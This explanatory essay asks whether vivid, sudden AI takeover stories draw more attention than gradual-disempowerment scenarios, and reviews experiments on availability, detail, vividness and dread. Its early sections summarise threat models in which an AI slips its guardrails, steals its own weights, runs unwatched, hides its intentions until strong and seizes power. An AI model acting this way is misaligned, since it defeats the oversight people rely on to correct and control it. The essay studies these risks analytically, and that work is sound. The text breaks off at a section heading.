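# How vivid stories shape attention to AI risks

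## What is being compared: AI risk scenarios, attention and vividness

Researchers who study how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe write scenarios, which are short accounts of different ways it might happen. In a sudden scenario, the catastrophe is one fast, overt event, typically an AI system seizing power from humans. In a gradual scenario, it builds up over years from many smaller changes, for example when people slowly lose their say in the economy and the state. Several writers on AI risk suspect that sudden scenarios get more attention than they should because they make better stories. Testing this suspicion first requires settling what the scenarios are, what counts as attention, and how much attention each scenario should get.

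### A story with a villain and a story without one

Three chapters of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tell the story of an AI system called Sable. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and Soares is its president. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) retells the plot. Sable gets past its safety guardrails, steals its own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and runs a copy of itself where nobody is watching. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and sends out probes to take more of the universe.

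*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another way humans could lose control. Companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems, because firms that insist on human oversight fall behind their competitors. Wages shrink as a share of the economy. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits instead of their citizens' labour, so they have less reason to care what those citizens want. Output keeps growing, and people may live well on capital income or state payments. In the worst version, AI operations eventually outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the world looks rich.

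The Sable story is much easier to tell. It has a character with a name and a plan, an event that begins on some particular day, and people who die of it. Anyone who tries to retell the slow decline runs into trouble with the grammar, since the subjects of the sentences keep turning out to be firms, tax systems and prices. Nobody in it needs to want humans out of the way. No date would go into the history books, and for a long stretch the victims may be better off than before. (The contrast is one of degree. Sable's plague lasts for years, which is sudden only next to decades of drift.)

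### The main scenarios

The takeover scenario draws most on the work of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces it to two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence and its goals are independent, so a system far more intelligent than people could have any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that such a system would protect itself and pursue its goal by any means necessary, which could include removing people who stand in the way. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent system given the job of making paperclips works out that humans might switch it off, and that their bodies contain atoms it could turn into paperclips. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) adds that a system can act at once if it has a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so great that every attempt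 to stop it fails, while a weaker system may hide its intentions until it is strong enough. In either case, people face what he calls a treacherous turn when it is too late to stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same conclusion by considering how engineers build current AI systems. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains their argument that developers adjust billions of numbers until the outputs look right, without understanding what the numbers do, so they shape a system's drives only indirectly. Evolution also shaped human drives indirectly, by giving us a taste for sugar, whose sweetness once reliably indicated energy. Humans later invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. A powerful AI system could satisfy its drives in ways just as far from what its developers intended.

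Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people want), wrote *What failure looks like* in 2019 in response to the common picture of AI failure, in which a malicious system surprises its creators. He thought failure would probably look different, and described it in two parts. Part I starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise someone's wealth on paper than their control over resources. Machine learning widens the gap between how well people achieve goals they can measure and goals they can't. In his scenario, police forces end up creating a false sense of security, and investors who try to use their profits for good are manipulated by their advisers into believing they have succeeded. People keep patching the measures until the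 patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning. Christiano expects real disagreement along the way about whether things are going badly, and thinks there may never be a point at which everyone agrees that they have.

Part II comes closer to having a villain, because its AI systems seek influence. Training searches through huge numbers of possible behaviours, and a system that seeks influence will score well, because doing what the trainers reward is a good way to get influence. Such systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail, and their failures set off others. Humans cannot recover, because they cannot get rid of the systems that remain. Christiano calls Part I a whimper and Part II a bang, but he also allows for a quiet version of Part II, in which military leaders give an order one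 day and find that it is ignored.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, describes a disaster with no single culprit in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story of a "production web", companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, sell cheap goods to a contented public and move too fast for regulators, until they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need. Critch then rewrites the story so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and again so that banks adapt instead of falling behind, but the ending stays the same. He argues that the thing to watch is competitive pressure, a process that runs its course whichever agents carry out the steps, much as a group walking to a restaurant gets there no matter who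 is in front. He asks researchers to look beyond the default "cast" of agents that people use in stories about the future.

The philosopher Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" from an "accumulative" hypothesis of AI risk, the pair of terms closest to "sudden" and "gradual". The decisive hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events that cause human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's potential. In the accumulative hypothesis, less severe disruptions build up over a long period and weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock triggers an irreversible collapse. She illustrates it with a story set in 2035, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" (manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, rights infringement). Criminals take over household devices, governments watch everyone, and AI-designed financial products that nobody can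 properly assess weaken the markets. Then a cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents, and riots and wars follow. She answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that earlier ones were far less interconnected, and she points to how fast COVID-19 became a global emergency. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, develops a similar view, in which harms from AI interact and together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.

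To make the accumulative hypothesis "more tangible and relatable", Kasirzadeh wrote a scenario with a specific year, an acronym and a blackout. Kulveit and colleagues use none of these, and the process they describe doesn't require any AI system to seek power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because those systems could not run without human labour and thought. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. If people were no longer needed, the incentive to keep them satisfied would disappear. Voters might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence it.

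### Speed, villains and structure

"Sudden" and "gradual" each combine several properties, such as speed and intent, that don't always occur together. In Critch's "flash war", which is as fast as any takeover, two countries set up systems to detect an attack and retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions and everyone dies, though nobody wanted that outcome. Yampolskiy describes the reverse in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, where a hostile AI gathers resources and influence for decades before it makes an openly hostile move.

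| Scenario | Who acts | Pace | Datable event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, as retold by Kraus | One AI system that wants control | Fast, with a plague lasting years | Pandemic |
| Part I of *What failure looks like* | Firms and agencies chasing measurable goals | Slow | None |
| Part II of *What failure looks like* | Many influence-seeking systems | Slow, then usually fast | Usually a cascade of failures |
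| Critch's production web | Competing companies | Years | None |
| Critch's flash war | Two states and their warning systems | Very fast | War |
| Perfect storm MISTER (Kasirzadeh) | Criminals, governments, firms | Years, then fast | Blackouts |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Nearly everyone, under competition | Slow | None |
| Patient hostile AI (Yampolskiy) | One AI system that wants control | Decades | A late first strike |

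This matters when testing whether drama attracts attention. If people talk more about Sable than about gradual disempowerment, the cause could be the speed, the villain or the death toll, and comparing only those two stories would not show which.

Policy analysts used to sort AI risks differently, into misuse, where someone uses a system for a malicious purpose, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added a third category, structural risk, which arises from incentives, competition or institutions, with no single misuser or faulty machine to blame. According to the abstract on GovAI's page, they worried that some dangers fit neither of the first two categories, such as the possibility that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence. Bales, who uses their scheme, describes systemic harms as diffuse changes that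 emerge from the actions of many agents.

Gradual disempowerment is entirely structural. A takeover counts as an accident in this scheme because the builders did not intend it, even though it looks deliberate within the story. The flash war is both an accident and a structural risk, because better sensors would make it less likely and so would less distrust between the two countries. Structural risks can therefore be sudden, so a finding that analysts neglect structural risks would not by itself show that they neglect slow scenarios.

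### Vividness, availability and salience

Vividness is the quality of being concrete, easy to picture, emotionally interesting and seemingly close. It is mainly a property of the description, so the same scenario can be vivid in a novel and dull in a risk register. Availability is how easily examples or images of an event come to mind. Laboratory experiments have found that people often judge probability by it. Salience is how much something stands out among the things a person could attend to, so it depends on the surroundings. For example, a line about human extinction is much more salient in a list of privacy complaints than in a list of extinction risks.

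The three often occur together, but the same scenario need not rank highest on all of them. Films have given most people an image of a robot uprising, which makes takeover available, or easy to bring to mind. But many people also know someone who has lost work to a machine, while no one has experienced a takeover. A gradual scenario about jobs could therefore be more available, even if it is dull to read about.

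Kasirzadeh thinks vivid risks get more attention in practice. She writes that decisive risks resonate with cognitive biases, touch deep fears and suit sensational media, while slow risks produce no such immediate reaction. She may be right, but she cites no study to support this in that passage.

Even if she is right, we could not infer from this which scenarios are true. A sudden scenario can be likely and a gradual one unlikely; house fires, for example, are vivid and do happen. The serious objections to each kind of AI scenario have little to do with how well it reads. Kraus doubts that Sable's world would have no real safety testing and no meaningful regulation, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out the social mechanisms by which people would resist.

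Each detail added to a story lowers the chance that the whole story comes true, because A, B and C all happening can never be more likely than A alone. Christiano accepts this about his own account, remarking that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept it, calling the details "hard calls" and the outcome an "easy call". In their view, the outcome can be predicted without the details, just as someone can be sure that a strong chess program will beat a human without knowing which moves it will make. Showing that Sable's exact path is far-fetched therefore doesn't refute their easy call, though that call may still be wrong.

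### Talk, credence and resources

People who say that sudden scenarios get "too much attention" may mean quite different things. Attention here means the time, talk or resources that people spend on a scenario. Talk includes news stories, speeches and conversations. Resources include researchers' hours, grants and other funding, and the tests that companies run. Credence, the probability a person gives to a claim, is separate from attention, though a skew in talk might well distort it.

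Writers easily shift between talk, credence and resources. Kasirzadeh says that decisive risks have captured public attention, which concerns talk, and that this may distort how people perceive the risks, which sounds like credence. Kasirzadeh also says that slow risks deserve comparable attention and resources. Kulveit and colleagues are speaking of resources when they say that misuse and abrupt takeover have motivated most work on AI existential risk. So is Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, who lists sudden loss of control among the risks that the leading AI companies' capability tests are typically based on. Chin adds gradual loss of control separately, as a threat that people increasingly find credible.

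A gap in one of the three is weak evidence of a gap in another. Newspapers could be full of stories about robot uprisings while most grants fund work on other scenarios. A researcher can also reasonably spend years on a scenario she thinks improbable. Bales says he is not describing the most probable future. He compares his work to NASA's study of how a mission might fail, where a failure need only be plausible enough to be worth preparing for.

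### How much attention would be right

An attentional skew is a gap between the attention a scenario gets and the attention it merits by some stated standard. Finding ten papers on takeover for every one on gradual disempowerment, for example, would not establish a skew without such a standard.

The simplest measure of how much attention a scenario merits is its probability, but this ignores how bad the scenario would be. Expected harm accounts for both by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give this as the usual way to quantify risk, but add that it fits existential risks badly because their probabilities are so speculative. A third measure is how much expected harm one more hour of work would prevent. If an hour lowers the probability of a loss *L* by Δ*p*, it prevents Δ*p* × *L* of expected harm.

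These standards can give different answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst puts the probability of a takeover at 4% and of gradual disempowerment at 8%. She rates the loss at 100 for the takeover, which kills everyone, and 40 for the disempowerment, which leaves people alive without a say. By probability, disempowerment merits twice the attention. By expected harm, takeover merits more, because its expected harm is 4 and that of disempowerment is 3.2. An even split of effort would therefore give takeover too much by the first standard and too little by the second. Now suppose many people already work on takeover and hardly anyone works on disempowerment, so that an extra hour cuts the chance of a takeover by one in a billion and the chance of disempowerment by one in a hundred million. The hour then does four times as much good on disempowerment, even though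 takeover has the larger expected harm.

The loss figures are open to dispute, since Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could also end in extinction. The standards also suit different complaints. How likely we judge a scenario to be should depend on the evidence, whatever the stakes. Expected harm is a fair guide to what the public should hear about, while a funder cares about what an extra hour would achieve.

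That last quantity is the hardest to estimate, and the scenario writers disagree about which problems need solving. Christiano presents both his gradual "whimper" and his sudden "bang" as results of failing to get AI systems to try to do what their users intend. If he is right, an hour spent on that problem helps prevent both kinds of failure, and it does little harm if a story like Sable's led the researcher to it. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, because obedient systems could still push people out of the economy. They also say that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for preventing this, which could mean that the first hours of work would be unusually valuable or would achieve nothing.

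## Laboratory experiments on imagining, recall and detail

Kasirzadeh suspects that sudden scenarios benefit from the way people think. Since the 1970s, psychologists have been testing mechanisms that could explain such an effect. People might judge an event more likely because examples come easily to mind, because they have just pictured it, or because someone has described it to them in detail. The experiments below used letters, elections, floods and cigarettes instead of AI. Nearly all of them measured credence or persuasion, so they provide only indirect evidence about how much discussion or research a scenario attracts.

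### Ease of recall

The idea of availability comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, and 105 of the 152 people chose the first position for most of the letters. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

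In another experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to very famous people of one sex, and 20 to less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who had to say which sex had more names, 80 wrongly picked the one with the very famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they remembered, and recalled about 12 of the very famous names and 8 of the less famous ones.

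Tversky and Kahneman thought it reasonable to judge how frequent something is by availability, the ease with which examples come to mind, because common things are usually easier to recall. Availability misleads when something else, such as fame, makes the examples easy to recall. It is a poor guide to AI catastrophes because people have no past ones to remember.

Listeners in the famous-names experiment may have gone by how many names they could recall, or by how easy recalling them felt. Schwarz and colleagues separated these explanations in 1991 by asking people to list either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had been assertive, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Twelve examples are better evidence of assertiveness than six, but they are also harder to recall. According to Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, people who listed twelve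 rated themselves as less assertive than those who listed six, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that they weren't assertive. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) report that the result reversed when people could blame the difficulty on distracting music. *The availability heuristic revisited* describes a similar test of frequency estimates with 28 students, who gave their highest estimates when they believed that something irrelevant had hindered their recall.

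These experiments were small, with only 9 or 10 people per group in the original one, and larger studies have supported the idea less strongly. Weingarten and Hutchinson pooled 263 studies that asked people for few or many examples. Where the examples bore directly on the judgement and the researchers expected the usual result, the average correlation was 0.25. It fell to between 0.16 and 0.19 after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. The feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of the effect. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated 12 experiments on a large, nationally representative sample. Only the assertiveness experiment failed to replicate.

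Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer also failed to reproduce the ease-of-recall effect in a study of 661 people, and found no effect of ease on eyewitnesses' confidence in three other studies. In three of the four studies, people who had to recall more did find the task harder, but this didn't change their judgements.

This counts against the theory that people judge by how easily cases come to mind. It counts less strongly against the simpler theory that they judge by how many cases they can recall, which would explain the famous names equally well. The two theories have opposite implications for how to change a sceptic's mind. Imagine a sceptic who is asked for a dozen ways society could slowly lose control to AI and gets stuck after four. Her estimate of the risk should fall if she judges by ease, but rise if she judges by the number of cases, since she probably began with fewer than four in mind.

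### Picturing an outcome

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether picturing an event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the other students did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would get into a major bowl game, but imagining did not have the same effect on predictions of the team's season record. Some students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, and this made no difference. Carroll concluded that earlier experiments, in which people explained a hypothetical event and then found it more likely, might have worked simply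 by making the event easier to imagine.

The football result should make us careful. Perhaps imagination affects judgments about a bowl game more than judgments about a season's record, because a bowl game is a single memorable event and a record is a tally, but one experiment can't establish that.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge how likely an event with no real precedent is by constructing a scenario that leads from the present to the event and considering how plausible it seems. If no reasonable scenario comes to mind, people think the event is impossible or very unlikely. A single compelling scenario can be enough to make the event seem probable, and may then make it harder to think of other scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman also suspected that people consider only simple scenarios, in which most things stay the same and few of the changes affect one another.

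Gradual disempowerment consists almost entirely of changes that affect one another, so if Tversky and Kahneman were right, we would expect people to underrate it for that reason alone. But they offered all this as conjecture, at the end of a paper whose experiments used letters, names and word pairs.

### How detail makes a story seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often break the rule that added detail cannot make a claim more probable, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known problem, Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. The great majority of participants thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. When the description said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman,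 almost everyone followed the rule.

Linda's feminism is a detail that fits her character, but scenario writers more often add a cause, which can similarly make a combination of events seem more likely than one of them alone. Of 115 students, 58% thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The error rate halved to 29% when the question combined one man's heart attack with another man's age, which did not help explain the heart attack.

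In another problem, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. 23% ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict. The share was 50% when the finding also said he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, although this excludes murders for any other motive.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts, first with 245 students. One half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America the following year that would drown more than 1,000 people, and gave an average of 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood of that size, and gave 3.1%. The researchers then went to a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, where most of their 115 participants were professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet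 Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. The other group judged the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland together with a complete suspension of relations, and put it at 0.47%, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

The effect was smaller for a third pair of questions. The forecasters gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% drop in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same drop with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman guessed that a large drop in consumption already makes people think of high prices, so mentioning them adds little. If so, naming a cause does the most to make a story seem likely when readers would not have thought of that cause themselves.

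Professional training clearly did not protect these forecasters. But each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves, and the experiment does not show which of the two averages was further from a sensible estimate. Reading about an invasion of Poland may alert a forecaster to a cause of a diplomatic break that she had overlooked. If someone then asked her about a break from any cause, she might well go above 0.47%. In that case the bare question produced the mistake, by bringing too few causes to mind. Likewise, someone who thinks an AI takeover more likely after reading about Sable could be falling for a good story or taking account of possibilities they had previously failed to imagine.

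The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that many such errors depend on the wording of the question. He holds that they can disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman had seen something similar in 1983. They asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, and 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25% did. Asking about frequencies is hard to do for AI catastrophes, because we have only one future and can't count outcomes across many.

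### Missing branches and split ones

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to work out how a system might fail. It begins with a failure, such as a car that won't start, and divides the possible causes into branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, with a final branch for all other problems. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, asked people to estimate the share of failures that belonged to each branch. When the researchers left out several major branches, people should have moved the missing share to "all other problems", but they moved very little of it. In one version, the share of that last branch should have grown about sixfold, but it less than doubled.

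Presenting one branch as two separate branches made that kind of failure seem more important, but adding detail to the tree had only small effects. This counts against the view that detail always makes a danger seem greater. Whether a cause had its own heading, and how many headings it had, mattered more in this experiment.

Even an undramatic list of AI risks could therefore mislead readers. If it covers takeover, bioterrorism and accidents but leaves out gradual loss of control, few readers will notice the omission. If it then splits takeover into separate entries for stolen weights and hidden goals, takeover will probably seem a larger share of the total risk.

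Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory of such effects in 1994, in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge the probability of descriptions, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

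*P*(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

If A is a general description that covers two separate cases, A₁ and A₂, the theory adds that

*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂).

Spelling out the cases is called unpacking. It can increase support by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked or making those possibilities more salient.

Suppose, for example, that "an AI catastrophe this century" has a support of 2 for some reader, and "no AI catastrophe this century" has a support of 8. She judges the probability of a catastrophe to be 2/10, or 20%. A friend then asks her about "a catastrophe through takeover, misuse or slow loss of control". These three have supports of 1.5, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.5, so her answer rises to 3.5/11.5, or about 30%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI. If the friend had instead unpacked the other side by listing ways the century could go well,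 her answer would have fallen.

Tversky and Koehler found gaps of this size in practice. Stanford students gave an average probability of 58% that a death was due to natural causes. Students who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave figures that added up to 73%.

The effect depends on which cases are listed. Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking a category into atypical cases can lower its judged probability. People thought a death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than a death from "disease", presumably because the examples drew their attention away from more common fatal diseases. Unpacking gradual disempowerment into obscure changes in tax policy might therefore make it seem less likely than leaving it vague would.

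### Simulating a new risk from old memories

Support theory leaves open where support comes from. Bordalo, Burro and colleagues proposed an answer for unfamiliar risks in *Imagining the Future* (2022). In their model, thinking about an event brings past experiences to mind, and experiences more similar to the event are more likely to come up. People then use these memories to simulate the event, which is easier when the memories closely resemble it. They judge the event probable if they can simulate it happening more easily than not happening. The memories compete, so recalling one experience makes a person less likely to recall another.

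The economists developed the model to explain a survey of Americans' beliefs about COVID-19 in 2020. Older people were less pessimistic about the virus than younger people, even though they were in far more danger from it. The model explains this through interference, since older people have more memories unrelated to a pandemic and these get in the way. People who had suffered other health problems were more pessimistic, even though those problems gave them no information about how deadly the new virus was. The team also ran an experiment on the risk of cyberattacks, in which they first prompted people to recall particular kinds of experience.

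The model could favour takeover if a question reminds people of a film about robots, or gradual disempowerment if it reminds them of, say, arguing with an automated system that no human would overrule.

### Five steps or five routes

Suppose that an AI catastrophe requires five steps, and that each has a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have happened. The probability that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Suppose that another catastrophe could happen in any of five independent ways, each with a probability of 0.08. The probability that none of them happens is 0.92⁵, or about 0.66, so the probability that at least one does is about 0.34, almost the same as for the first catastrophe.

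The five-step story feels more likely than the five routes. Readers of the story find each step likely given the one before, so they reach the end without meeting anything implausible, while readers of the routes find each one unlikely and tend to dismiss them one by one. Tversky and Kahneman warned in 1983 that scenarios make an outcome reached by a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways.

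Part of the reason may be that people start from the first number they see and don't move far enough away from it. In one of the 1973 experiments, Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there. A reader who did the same with the two catastrophes, and got only halfway from the single figure to the right answer, would put the five-step story at 0.56 and the five routes at 0.21.

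Adding a sixth step at 0.8 lowers the probability of the story to 0.26, while adding a sixth route at 0.08 raises the probability of the other catastrophe to 0.39. The extra step may well make the story more convincing, though, if it supplies a cause that readers had been missing. If the writer of the second account forgets two of the five routes, its calculated probability drops to 0.22, and the fault-tree experiment suggests that few readers will notice the omission.

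Either shape can occur in more than one kind of AI scenario. Critch's production web develops gradually, but it is still a chain of steps. Sable's story is also a chain, but a reader who judges Yudkowsky and Soares's "easy call" by the plausibility of that one chain is making the wrong calculation, and could estimate a probability that is too high or too low.

### Vivid messages and persuasion

In the conjunction experiments, the extra detail changes the claim, because an invasion followed by a diplomatic break is a different event from a diplomatic break. Researchers studying vividness keep the claim the same but change its presentation, for example by replacing a diagram with a photograph, or statistics with one patient's story. A novelistic AI scenario both adds detail that changes the claim and presents it more vividly.

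Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory studies in 1982 and found the effect of vividness "weak if existent at all". Blondé and Girandola quote this finding in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (2016). To test it with more data, they pooled 43 experiments and found that vivid messages were more persuasive, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.31 for attitudes and 0.39 for intentions. *d* is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. At 0.31, the average reader of the vivid message has a more favourable attitude than about 62% of those who read the plain one.

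The true effect may be smaller. Without the outliers, the figures drop to 0.17 and 0.22. Blondé and Girandola also left out studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the means, which removes some of the failures. They judged publication bias unlikely because a statistical test for it fell just short of significance, but their plots of the results were lopsided in the way such bias would produce. Their total of 7,575 participants also counts some people twice, because it adds the 4,468 in studies of attitudes to the 3,107 in studies of intentions, and 17 experiments measured both. Counting each person once gives 5,188.

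Individual results range from clearly negative effects to enormous positive ones, so the average is of little use in predicting the effect of any particular message. The effect on attitudes was smaller for negative topics, such as disease, than for positive ones, and AI warnings are surely negative.

An experiment by Smith and Shaffer, in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, suggests one reason for the variation. Students read health advice, including the point that alcohol slows reactions. One vivid version warned of "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", and another mentioned reactions slowed "to a snail's pace". Readers of the first remembered an average of 6.5 of the message's arguments, while readers of the second remembered 4.2, the same as those who read a plain version. The accident illustrates the danger of drinking, but the snail distracts from it. Similarly, the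 Sable story might help a reader remember the argument that engineers shape a system's drives only indirectly, or she might remember only the microscopic factories.

These results don't show how vividness affects probability judgements. In these experiments, attitudes are ratings of how good or bad something is, such as a product or smoking, and intentions are plans to act. A photograph of a diseased lung could make a smoker determined to quit without changing her estimate of the chance of cancer, perhaps because it frightens or disgusts her. Someone can also decide that an event is more likely than she thought and do nothing about it. An effect of 0.31 on attitudes is therefore compatible with a vivid takeover story raising readers' estimates of the chance of a takeover a lot, a little or not at all.

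*The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, by Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, came closer to measuring belief. Hansen and Wänke (2010) had found, in an experiment with 46 people, that concrete wording makes trivia seem more likely to be true, with an effect size of 0.48. People were readier to believe that a poet "wrote" a play than that the play "is by" the poet. Henderson and colleagues published their plan in advance and repeated the experiment with about five times as many people, once in person and once online. The effect sizes were 0.08 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero. Changing a verb adds very little vividness, so a full-length story could still have an effect.

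Taylor and Thompson thought laboratory experiments might miss the effect of vividness because participants usually get a single message and know they are supposed to read it. In ordinary life, many messages compete for attention, and a vivid one may get more of it. Frey and Eagly tested this in 1993 by letting people attend to whatever they liked. Smith and Shaffer report that the vivid message was less persuasive than the plain one, though a message could attract attention without being persuasive.

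Blondé and Girandola describe two further experiments in which people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, although these messages changed their attitudes no more than plain ones did. Commentators who are sure that dramatic AI stories are swaying the public may be making the same mistake.

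## Surveys and experiments on dread, sudden loss and slow harm

People fear some dangers more than others even when the descriptions are equally dull. For example, people dread nuclear power more than smoking, although smoking kills far more of them. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tried to measure the qualities behind such differences, including whether a hazard kills many people at once or a few at a time. If sudden deaths frighten people more than the same number of slow ones, an AI takeover would frighten them more than a gradual catastrophe, however well someone told the two stories.

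### How psychologists measure dread

The psychometric method, the standard approach, began with *How safe is safe enough?* by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978). They gave 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, a list of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants ranked the items by the risk of dying from them, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Others judged the benefits to society in the same way.

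Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales. They judged how voluntarily people take the risk, how soon death follows, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how much skill or care can protect someone, and how new it is. They also judged whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at a gut level, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

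After averaging the answers, the researchers had nine numbers for each hazard. Many of the scales rose and fell together. Hazards that people saw as voluntary, for instance, also tended to seem controllable. Factor analysis is a way of finding a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that would account for such correlations. It gives each scale a loading on each factor, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two go together. With two unrelated factors, the correlation between scales *j* and *k* should be roughly

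*r*(*j*, *k*) ≈ *a*(*j*, 1) × *a*(*k*, 1) + *a*(*j*, 2) × *a*(*k*, 2),

where *a*(*j*, 1) is the loading of scale *j* on factor 1.

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study online with 75 Americans. In their results, the scale for killing many people at once had loadings of −0.18 and 0.85 on the two factors, and the scale for gut-level dread had −0.20 and 0.90. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.80 between the scales, and the actual correlation was 0.68. Together the two factors accounted for 84% of the variation in the ratings, so replacing the nine ratings for each hazard with two numbers loses little information.

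Psychologists call one factor dread and the other unfamiliarity, or unknown risk. In the 2016 results, a hazard scored high on dread if people saw it as uncontrollable, frightening and able to kill many at once, and to a lesser extent if they saw it as involuntary and fatal. It scored high on unfamiliarity if they saw it as new and poorly understood, with delayed effects. The 1978 factors were less distinct because the scales for dread and for many deaths at once had sizeable loadings on both. Later studies, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), settled on the broader version of dread that includes lack of control.

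In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier laypeople thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts seemed to mean something else by "risk". In *Rating the Risks*, their judgements closely followed the number of people each hazard kills in a year and had no relation to any of the nine scales.

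An AI takeover would presumably score high on dread, because it is uncontrollable and could kill everyone. Gradual disempowerment would score high on unfamiliarity, since its effects come late and few people understand them, but it might well score low on dread. These are guesses, as neither scenario was on the list. Participants had to consider the risk of dying, and by that measure a future in which everyone lives comfortably but has no say would hardly count as a risk.

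### The same deaths, all at once or spread out

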